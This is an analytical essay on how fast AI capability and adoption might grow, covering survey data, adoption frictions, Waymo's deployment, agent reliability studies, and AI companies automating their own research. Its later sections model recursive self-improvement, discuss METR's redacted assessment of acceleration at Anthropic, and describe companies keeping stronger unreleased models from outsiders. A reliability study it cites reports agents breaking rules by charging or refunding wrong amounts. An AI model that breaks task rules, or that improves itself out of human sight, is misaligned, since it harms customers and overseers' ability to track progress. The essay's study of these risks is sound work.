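| Used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of work hours with AI help | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

All three measures rose, but mostly because more people used AI. Dividing the second row by the first suggests that users had AI's help for about 15% of their hours in 2024 and 16% in 2026, assuming they work about as long as everyone else. Dividing the third row by the second suggests that an hour with AI help saved about 23 minutes in 2024 and 21 minutes in 2026. The estimated saving per hour did not grow, even though models improved a great deal in between. These are workers' own estimates, and people who started later may have had less use for AI, so the true saving for a given task could have grown. Still, the figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than Alexander's.

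The same figures are much less informative about the future. If the share of work hours with AI help keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach half of all work hours in about 35 years. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will take under nine. We cannot judge which is more likely from less than two years of data, and the first path would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view far better than the second.

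Other surveys also find that AI use is common but limited. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In technology, 44% used it daily, compared with 8 to 17% in most other industries. Among employees whose organisations had introduced AI, 65% said in May that it had helped their productivity, while 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that by May 2026, 62% of Americans used generative AI at work or in private life, and about a quarter of these users did so every day.

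Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on who is surveyed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one part of the business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative Census Bureau survey and found that only 18% of American firms did so in the winter of 2025–26. The share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms adopt more. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were less widely used. In nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of organisations in the McKinsey survey used them at scale.

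AI shows signs of affecting the economy, though economists disagree about how much. Stanford HAI lists studies in which AI helped customer-support agents resolve 14 to 15% more issues per hour and software developers complete 26% more code changes. American productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the average of the previous decade, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks this may be the start of larger gains as firms finish reorganising. But a survey of 6,000 executives in four countries found that AI had so far made little difference to their firms' productivity. Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, notes that American unemployment was still under 5% in May 2026, and that employment and pay were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable.

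By September 2025, employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its 2022 peak, while the number of older developers kept growing. But Stanford HAI also reports that between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose more in the occupations least exposed to AI than in those most exposed, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the overall rise in unemployment.

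Customer support is a useful case because chatbots suit the work and few laws restrict it. If every support team had gained the 14% in issues resolved per hour, it could have handled the same number of requests with about 12% fewer people. Stanford HAI reports that the number of US support agents aged 22 to 25 has fallen since 2022, but the number of older agents has kept growing. So even in customer support, AI had not cut jobs in every age group by September 2025, when the data end.

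Bonney and colleagues also examined whether informal use of AI, of the kind Alexander describes, has the same effects as formal adoption. Some workers use AI in firms that have not adopted it, and some firms adopt AI that their workers do not use for their own tasks. Only 2% of firms using AI reported cutting jobs because of it. But employment tended to fall in firms that had built AI into more of their functions and invested in their operations. Once the researchers accounted for this, workers' own use of AI was not linked to employment changes. The study cannot show that AI caused the falls, since a shrinking firm may turn to AI to save money. If AI did cause them, employment depends mainly on formal adoption, which is slower than informal use.

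### Which frictions better AI reduces

Whether these delays would persist in a fast takeoff depends on what causes them. Bick and colleagues compared workers' use of AI with their "exposure", meaning how much of their work AI could in principle help with. Exposure explained only about half of the variation in use. Some people use AI for many more tasks than others who do similar work, even though both have access to the same chatbots, so something other than the models' raw ability must explain the difference. Better models might still reduce it by being easier to use or trust.

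The table sorts the main frictions by what better AI could do about them.

| Friction | What better AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Make fewer errors and catch its own | Proof of reliability in real use |
| Integration | Connect itself to old software and records | Permission to access them |
| Training | Need less instruction from users | Habits and distrust |
| Liability | Make a harmful mistake less likely | Deciding who pays for one |
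| Licensing | Prepare applications and evidence | Trials and official decisions |
| Procurement | Write bids and compare suppliers | Budgets, tenders and approvals |
| Collective action | Draft plans and model their effects | Agreement between the parties |

The first three frictions have already shrunk in some places as AI and its products improved. On unreliability, Stanford HAI describes a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI than without it. METR later struggled to repeat the experiment, mainly because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. It concluded that AI was probably speeding them up by late 2025. So within about a year, a good reason not to adopt AI had weakened or disappeared for this group.

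Integration can also be much quicker the second time. Epoch AI examined data from OpenRouter, a service that sells developers access to many models, and found that nearly all use of Anthropic's models moved to the newest one within two months. A firm that has connected one model to its software can often replace it with a better one by changing little else. So firms may have to do much of the slow work only once, and a fast takeoff could reach them through connections they made years earlier. However, developers on OpenRouter are unusually keen adopters, and a better model will only do the same job better unless someone decides to give it a larger one.

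ChatGPT's "thinking" models are a good example of training as a source of friction. Fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day before OpenAI released GPT-5 with a feature that chose the right kind of model automatically. Their use then rose dramatically, though people had not learned to choose better. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as a sign that companies have to do the hard work of building products. That is true, but it also shows that a learning curve can disappear suddenly when software makes the choice that users would otherwise have to learn to make.

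Better AI has no such direct effect on the other four frictions. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although better technology has been available for decades and the costs of not modernising have become enormous. They blame coordination problems and institutions that are hard to reform. A very capable AI could quickly design a better system, but that would not remove these obstacles.

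Greater capability can even add to this kind of friction. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that complex models are harder to validate, so a hospital may need longer to approve a better but less understandable tool. They also say that competition in law is so strong that productivity gains lead to an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit produce ten times as many documents, the judge has more to read. Governments can also add friction on purpose. Automated trading is thought to have played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices, and regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

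Liability is harder to classify than the table suggests, because the same law can discourage AI at one level of capability and encourage it at another. Suppose that a doctor misses 5 diagnoses in 100 and a chatbot misses 10. A doctor who follows the chatbot against her own judgement is taking a legal risk. If a later version misses only 1 in 100, overruling it may be the greater risk. Courts would probably take years to accept this, since they tend to judge doctors by what other competent doctors do. But hospitals and insurers could expect the courts to change and act before they do, in which case liability would push them towards AI without any change in the law.

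The fixed-friction version of independence looks wrong, since several frictions have already fallen as AI improved. The human-adaptation version holds up better. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later restatement of their case, Narayanan and Kapoor name three of the limits between a new capability and its economic effects: building products, changing how organisations work, and dealing with regulation. AI could plausibly do most of the product building, some of the organisational change, and only the paperwork for regulation. The delay left under a fast takeoff would depend largely on how much of the current delay comes from regulation and from people having to reach agreement, which nobody has measured for a whole economy.

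### Motors could not redesign factories

Past technologies cannot fill this gap, because almost none of them could help with their own adoption. People had to discover by trial and error that electric motors let them get rid of a factory's overhead shafts. The forty-year total doesn't show how much of the delay was discovery and how much was construction, retraining and waiting for old buildings to wear out. In terms of the lag model, history gives only the sum of the work that AI could do and the work that it could not, while the dispute is about how much of each there is.

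Suppose a factory owner in 1885 had consulted an engineer who already understood the factories of 1925. The engineer could have drawn the new floor plan at once and warned the owner which experiments would fail. The owner would still have had to pay for a new building and persuade the workers to accept new jobs. The advice would have brought most of the benefits forward by decades if finding out what worked took 30 of the 40 years, but would have changed little if it took only 5. AI that far exceeded human experts might give every organisation this kind of advice at once, though Kapoor and Narayanan would object that much of what it needed to know is unwritten and differs from one firm to the next.

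The internet is a partial exception because it helped a little with its own adoption, by letting people download software and learn how to use it. Kapoor and Narayanan count it among the technologies that took several decades to change the economy, so that help did not make it spread in a few years. But the internet only carried instructions that people still had to follow.

History is good evidence about the frictions that AI cannot remove. Elections, trials and negotiations took a long time before AI, and their participants are still people. Critics sometimes say that history has no bearing on AI at all. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies. That is logically right, since a technology that will later spread very fast could look ordinary for its first few years.

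The evidence from 2024 to 2026 has a similar limit. Capability rose quickly while use at work rose steadily, which counts against the idea that better models automatically spread faster, but people still did most of the adapting in those years. OpenAI, for example, sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers so that its models could give useful advice on pesticides. Recording how many hours of human work each such installation takes would be a more direct test. If the hours stay the same as models improve, Narayanan and Kapoor can expect friction to persist in a faster takeoff. If the hours fall towards zero, only the delays from law, trust and agreement will be left to slow AI down.

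## Self-driving cars: deployment as a limit on capability

Friction in hospitals and offices delays the use of AI that already exists. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption also slows AI development, because systems have to learn some things from real work. Their main example is the self-driving car. In his slides, Narayanan writes that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so adoption "puts a speed limit on innovation". If this feedback from deployment is strong enough, a fast takeoff cannot happen while institutions are still adopting AI slowly.

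### How a car gets to harder roads

A company first lets its cars drive in easy conditions, such as wide, dry streets at low speed, with a person ready to take over. The cars record what they encounter, including situations they handle badly. Engineers use these records to train and test a better version of the software. If it does well enough, the company and its regulators let the cars drive in slightly harder conditions, where they run into new problems and the cycle starts again.

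AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's DeepMind, went through a similar cycle when it learned chess by playing against itself. It started with little more than the rules and a lot of computing power, and Steve Newman reports in Second Thoughts that it was better than any human in history after three hours. Self-driving cars took over two decades. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the difference to the consequences of errors, which limit how much bigger each round can be than the last. AlphaZero could play a million bad games without hurting anyone. Its practice board was also identical to the real one, whereas simulated streets leave things out. Newman describes driverless cars that crowded into a parking lot to wait for passengers and honked at one another in the middle of the night, a situation few engineers would have thought to simulate.

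A little statistics shows why the early rounds are so slow. If serious failures happen at random, at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when

n = 3 ÷ r.

A company that wants to be fairly sure of less than one failure per million miles has to drive about three million miles without a failure. This would take 100 cars 300 days if each drove 100 miles a day. It would take 3,000 cars only ten days, but the company can't responsibly deploy that many until it has the evidence. Strictly, it should also restart the count whenever it changes the software.

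The cycle speeds up as the fleet grows. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, Waymo covers three million miles in about eight days, but it would still need over two years to show that a failure happens less than once in 100 million miles.

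Waiting for data probably explains only part of the two decades. When the work began, engineers did not have today's neural networks, so some of the delay came from inventing the technology. A company that started now might get through the same rounds much faster.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

When Newman compared Waymo with AlphaZero, Waymo did not yet offer rides on freeways or in snow. It has since grown quickly. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that it gave over 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas in February 2026, and that by the end of October it operated in 15 cities and listed 15 more as next. That same month, Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, it added nearly 250 square miles to five of its service areas within a week.

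Freeways have been harder for Waymo. It began offering freeway rides, stopped them for more than two months, and gradually resumed them from the end of July. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned its cars from freeways after they drove into work zones, which the department called "an imminent hazard to public safety". Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. Robinson (2026), in *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*, calls the pause temporary.

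Robotaxi companies also expand into bad weather and foreign cities in stages. Waymo wrote in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its cars could already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was using the same step-by-step approach for snow. Waymo plans to expand to London and Tokyo. Uber's robotaxis were already on London's streets in September 2026, but they were not yet driverless (CBS News, *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel*).

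The freeway episode fits the idea of deployment feedback well, because the cars moved to harder roads, ran into a problem there, and lost access. The ban also slows Waymo's learning, since it now has to study work zones through simulation, through supervised driving, or on smaller roads. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for as they spread to more cities.

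California's figures are more mixed. Hubbard reports that Waymo had 201 collisions there in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, although it drove 18% more miles. The rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters with comparable data. But remote staff had to help the cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same as in the second quarter.

Waymo's expansion also suggests a limit to the argument, because most of what the cars learned in the first cities seems to work in later ones. The counts for February and October may not be strictly comparable, but a company that had to learn driving from scratch in each city could hardly have added so many cities in eight months. If that is typical, the need for deployment feedback greatly delays the first capable system but has much less effect on how fast its copies spread.

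### What follows if AI must learn from use

If law firms and hospitals adopt AI slowly, the AI encounters few real cases and improves slowly, which gives other law firms and hospitals less reason to adopt it. A fast takeoff would have to break this cycle. If AI improved rapidly without wide use, that would therefore be evidence against slow takeoff and also, though perhaps less strongly, against slow diffusion.

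Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that powerful AI needs feedback from wide use. They give slow diffusion a 90% chance if it does and a 60% chance if it doesn't, since laws and reorganisation would still take time. Overall, they give slow diffusion a 78% chance. Then capabilities shoot up with little use, which they had considered 5% likely if AI needs the feedback and 50% likely otherwise. The chance that AI needs the feedback falls to

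(0.6 × 0.05) ÷ (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 13%,

and the chance of slow diffusion falls to 64%. In this example slow takeoff has lost its main support, but slow diffusion has lost only one of several.

The circle also depends on AI needing wide use, rather than just some use, to improve. Waymo learned to drive in a few places. The AI Futures Project notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day and asks how efficiently an AI would have to learn to get something useful from them. AI helped with only about 6% of American work hours in 2026. Models improved a great deal in the two years before that, so a small part of the economy was able to supply whatever feedback they needed.

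Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that conversations are a poor substitute for experience on the job, because chat logs seldom record whether a patient recovered or a contract held up in court. The lessons AI is missing may be available only in organisations that have not adopted it.

### Could AI learn in the laboratory instead?

In her debate with Narayanan, Cotra suggests that AI could do most of its learning where practice is easy to get, in games, code and simulations, and then apply what it learned to the real world. For example, ten million rounds of video games might reduce the number of real examples it needs to become a lawyer from ten million to 10,000. If law firms could supply 100 suitable cases a day, the AI would need 100 days rather than 274 years.

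Cotra also has a different explanation for what Narayanan calls the capability-reliability gap, in which a system can do a task but can't be trusted to do it every time. She thinks the cause may be one or two abilities that are still below human level, especially noticing one's own mistakes and learning from few examples. An AI that acquired them might become reliable at many tasks at once, without long practice at each.

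Narayanan's doubts about transfer come partly from the consequences of errors. He found AI tools that research a question and write a report more useful than agents that shop online, because the shopping agents' mistakes are costly. He also thinks models have trouble understanding context. He likes to play rock-paper-scissors with each new model and let it go first, so he wins every time. When he asks why he is so good at the game, the model gives a silly explanation, such as that he must be able to read robot minds, and misses the fact that players in a chat take turns. By early 2025, one model could identify that he was choosing his moves to beat it, but it still failed to account for the turns. Narayanan's hunch was that better reasoning would not make up for this trouble with context, though he said experiments could change his mind.

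Scott Alexander, writing on behalf of the AI Futures Project, objects that teenagers need only months of occasional practice to learn to drive, and some drive acceptably after 10 to 20 hours. Any natural limit on how fast something can learn to drive must therefore be far above the speed at which cars have learned so far. He concludes that the real limit is data efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of each example. He expects AI's data efficiency to keep improving and sees no reason for it to stop at the human level.

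Teenagers have already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. This could be raised as an objection to Cotra's argument, but it supports the argument, because they did nearly all of that learning without driving.

Learning to drive is different from proving that you can. An examiner can license a teenager after a short test because they know roughly how people who pass it will behave. Nobody has comparable experience with a new AI, and if it has a hidden flaw, so does every car that runs it. Even if it learned to drive in 20 hours, it might still need three million miles of driving to show that serious failures are rare. Better data efficiency does not shorten the testing, at least until regulators accept other kinds of evidence, such as simulation.

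Takeoff and diffusion are both slow if AI needs real use to learn. But if real use is needed only to prove that AI is reliable, AI could become very capable in a laboratory and still wait years for permission to drive, prescribe drugs or sign documents. Alexander's objection therefore weakens the case for slow takeoff much more than the case for slow diffusion in dangerous work.

In Second Thoughts, Newman asks whether advanced AI can be developed in a laboratory. In the *AI 2027* scenario, one company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, which would be impossible if deployment feedback were essential. Newman also describes an intermediate possibility, in which AI becomes superhuman at something a laboratory can teach, such as programming, and in the process gains general skills that let it learn other work with little feedback. He thinks the dispute over AI's speed depends mostly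 on whether there is a fast path to such general systems and whether people choose to keep control of them.

### What Narayanan said would change his mind

In April 2025 Narayanan named several results that would count against the speed limit, besides the reliable personal assistant within a year or two. Two were strong generalisation from games to open-ended tasks and truly convincing simulations. The strongest evidence would be a real-world skill that AI had learned mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. He would even be persuaded by an agent that could shop reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to be a barrier for long.

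The biggest change since then has been in games. In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, AI has to work out the rules and goals of small, unfamiliar games by playing them without instructions. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games and leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

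Eight months is too short for slow institutions to have played much part in this, so it is a clear example of capability rising without wide use. It also supports Alexander, because learning a new game from scratch tests data efficiency. It is weaker evidence of transfer, because the test shows that AI can learn unfamiliar games, whereas Narayanan asked about going from games to open-ended tasks in which mistakes have serious consequences. OpenAI may also have trained the model on similar games. Cotra said in 2025 that outsiders can't measure transfer properly unless they know what a model was trained on, and they usually don't. The 30-point gap between the two setups also suggests that the software around a model still matters a great deal, as Narayanan and Kapoor say of products.

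Narayanan's finding that reliability has lagged behind accuracy comes from his own group's study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 tasks in which they handled simulated airline customers. The agents tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agents' tools fail.

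| Part of reliability | Question | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Little better |
| Robustness | Does it cope with rewording, new formats and faulty tools? | Modestly better with rewording; most models already coped with the rest |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Better on average; mixed at telling its successes from its failures |
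| Safety | Does it break rules, and how badly? | Far fewer violations |

The overall score, which leaves out safety, rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Even recent agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. The most common violation with airline customers was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working alone.

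The score has a peculiarity that makes the gap look worse than it may feel to a user. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then

consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.

An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score of 1 for it, just like one that always succeeds. Suppose an old agent always succeeds at 30% of tasks, always fails at 60%, and succeeds half the time at the other 10%. A new agent always succeeds at 90% and succeeds half the time at the other 10%. Both have a consistency of 0.9, but the old agent fails in 65% of attempts and the new one in only 5%. A nearly flat score therefore does not mean that agents fail as often as they used to. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated reliability from accuracy, which is useful for finding out what needs work.

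They also used only two sets of tasks and one way of turning each model into an agent for each set. The newest models they tested came out before GPT-6.2 Astra, so their results don't show whether the abilities behind its ARC-AGI-3 score also made it more reliable.

Evidence from software seems to support Cotra more. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, examined Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticised Google for describing a prompt of many thousands of lines as a single prompt, and for not checking whether the agents had copied existing code. But they accepted that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods, with little or no help, without getting stuck or confused. To do this, agents must be able to avoid or correct many of their mistakes, at least in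 software.

The reliable personal assistant seems further off. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without a person. The assistant that would have changed his mind needs all three, if sending emails and buying flights count as high-stakes.

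On this evidence, deployment feedback limits some capabilities much more than others. An agent that writes code can run the program, see it fail, and try again thousands of times a day at little cost. An agent that books flights or treats patients can't do this, and neither can a car on a freeway. Takeoff could therefore be fast in programming and slow in medicine. Much of AI research consists of writing and running programs, so in this respect it is more like AlphaZero learning chess than Waymo learning to drive on freeways.

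## AI companies automating their own research

If AI can learn programming in a laboratory, the organisations that matter most for takeoff are the AI companies themselves. An AI company can give its staff a new model as soon as it runs. Its engineers know better than anyone what the model does well, few laws restrict how they use it, and the company doesn't have to go through procurement to use its own product. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its software in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Across the American economy, AI helped with about 6% of work hours that spring. Lines of code and hours of work are different units, but that can hardly explain so wide a gap.

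In the lag model, AI companies are the sector with almost no lag, and they are the only sector whose product is AI capability. Adopting AI makes a law firm's contracts cheaper, but it may help an AI company produce its next model sooner, even if other sectors are still adopting the last one. If automated research is enough for a fast takeoff, slow adoption elsewhere will not prevent it.

Slow adoption could still delay takeoff by leaving AI companies with less money to spend. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes these companies as balancing enormous research spending against a cycle of raising capital, buying computing power, and turning it into revenue from customers. If customers adopt AI slowly, a company can afford fewer chips. But investors can pay for years of research before customers arrive, so this limit holds only while investors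 want to see sales.

### Cotra's scenario of delayed impact

In Ajeya Cotra's scenario of a sudden shock, these companies have little reason to make AI useful to anyone else for a while. In a debate with Narayanan, Cotra argued that the companies see a fully general system as the grand prize and put just enough effort into products to keep investors excited. A great personal assistant, for example, is hard to build now but would be much easier after AI had improved itself for a few years. A company that expects this will postpone the assistant and use its AI for AI research and chip design. People outside would see modest products for a few years, and then a system far more flexible than they expected from using ChatGPT.

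Narayanan thought this unlikely, mainly because he believed AI has to learn from deployment. He also pointed out that the companies had put much more effort into products than they had hoped to.

What has happened since fits neither of them perfectly. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that self-improvement has helped Google's AI laboratory launch models sooner rather than hold them back. However, the companies do have stronger models than the ones they sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one jump and otherwise the old rate of progress. Including the unreleased models rules out that reading. Outsiders therefore already see the acceleration late, although a delay of months would be much less dangerous than the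 few years that Cotra fears.

### Amdahl's law

How much faster research can go depends on the parts that AI does not speed up. Computer engineers calculate this with Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s),

where p is the share of the original work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If a project used to take 100 days, and AI does half of the work 100 times faster, the project now takes 50.5 days, so the speed-up is about 2.

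| Share of work accelerated (p) | Speed-up if s = 100 | Limit if that work takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 2 | 2 |
| 90% | About 9 | 10 |
| 99% | About 50 | 100 |

Sceptics usually cite the law to show that a few slow steps can hold everything up. The table also shows that most of the speed-up comes from automating the last part of the work. Automating the first half only doubles the pace, while going from 90% to 99% makes it more than five times faster again. So even if AI takes on a gradually rising share of AI research, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the pace could still rise abruptly.

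At Anthropic, code review has already become a bottleneck, because once Claude was writing most of the code, people could not review it fast enough. The company now has Claude check every proposed change as well. A retrospective test found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Review is still a bottleneck, even though AI now does part of it.

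Anthropic's staff are still better than AI at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. Anthropic estimates that this direction-setting makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If it took 5% of researchers' time before AI, automating everything else could make them up to 20 times faster. A fast takeoff could therefore happen even if people kept making every important decision in the laboratory.

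### From more code to more research

The law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before, but people tend to change the mix when one kind of work becomes easier. Anthropic reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, calculated that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, their code output could at most double. An eightfold rise means that they now use more code for each piece of research, for instance by trying variations that they would once have skipped.

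Kwa therefore uses a model in which more code can partly make up for less of everything else. With half the time spent on coding and no help from AI on other work,

research output = 8^0.5 = 2.8 times the old level.

Kwa lowers this to about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The true figure could be lower still. If AI needs 1.8 times as many lines to do the same thing, the estimate falls to around 2. Some of the code is also barely useful. For example, Kwa's colleagues have made elaborate visualisers for their projects that nobody would have written by hand. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

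A researcher who works 2.5 times faster does not make AI progress 2.5 times faster, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up in progress = (speed-up in labour)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45.

By Greenblatt's rule, researchers with the same computing power would have to work about 3.5 times faster to double the rate of progress. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that AI let them produce four times as much, which by this rule would more than double the rate of progress. Yet Anthropic wrote in April that AI's contribution was well short of a doubling. Anthropic suspects that the staff estimate was somewhat too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more doubtful, and calls the evidence at that point "extremely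 limited".

### When self-improvement feeds on itself

Amdahl's law describes how much a given AI can speed up research. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), the research also improves the AI, so the pace depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought, models the returns to software research. In the model, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Software efficiency means how much AI can do with a given amount of computing power.

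Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the speed of research. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Therefore

length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2.

Progress accelerates only if this ratio is below 1, which requires r to be greater than 1. If the first doubling takes a year, an r of 1.5 gives roughly the pattern in the earlier example of RSI, with a thousandfold gain in under four and a half years. If r is 0.8, the same gain takes about 25 years. People who disagree modestly about r can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether takeoff will be fast or slow.

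Nobody can measure r for fully automated AI research yet. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated it in 2024 for several older kinds of software, including chess programs and image recognition. Some of the estimates were above 1 and others were below it. Eth and Davidson argue that automation could set off a runaway feedback loop, but they also examine two things that might stop it. One is the time it takes to train each new model. If training takes three months, a company that trains its models one after another can produce only four a year, however quickly its AI finds improvements.

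The other obstacle is computing power. If research speed follows Greenblatt's rule and the number of chips is fixed, doubling software efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55). With r at 1.5, each doubling now takes 8% longer than the last, and the thousandfold gain takes nearly 15 years. Progress would accelerate only if r were above about 1.8.

This calculation may overstate how much a fixed supply of chips would slow the loop, because more efficient software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If the computing power each experiment needed fell as fast as software improved, a fixed supply would not slow the loop at all. That would probably happen if researchers could learn what they needed from small models, but it would not if they had to test each idea at close to full size.

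The dispute over computing power also bears on whether takeoff depends on the outside world. Kwa writes that computing power is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's rule adds about 1.6 times as much research input. To keep that up, other companies have to build chip factories, power stations and data centres, and officials have to approve them. So if experiments need ever more chips, AI research depends on some of the slowest sectors of the economy. Slow takeoff and slow diffusion would then partly share a cause, though not the deployment feedback that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise.

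### The speed-up measured in 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks has come from AI companies.

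Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic probably improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in the year from October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

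The doubling is less certain than it sounds. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR's team was not unanimous, and that other reasonable fits to the benchmark data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Progress at Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. One employee told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR found other evidence more informative than the benchmarks, but Anthropic removed most of it from the published version to avoid helping competitors.

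The various figures for Anthropic are easy to confuse, because they measure different things.

| What became faster | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times | Anthropic's records, second quarter of 2026 |
| Researchers' output | About 2.5 times | Kwa's model, based on those records |
| Staff members' own work | 4 times, then 12 times | Staff estimates in March and October 2026 |
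| Improvement of the models | About 2 times | METR, October 2026 |

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the last row implies a figure close to the 12 in the row above it. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. If labour and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because ideas have become harder to find during a year of rapid progress. Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

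The tenfold figure depends on Cotra's assumptions about how research works, and Greenblatt's rule would require only 3.5 times. The extrapolation is even less certain because it relies on a single year's change in pace and assumes that the loop will keep strengthening itself, which is the point in dispute in the debate over r. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) offers some support for it, reporting that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part that matters most for a forecast.

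In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International explains self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve the next models.

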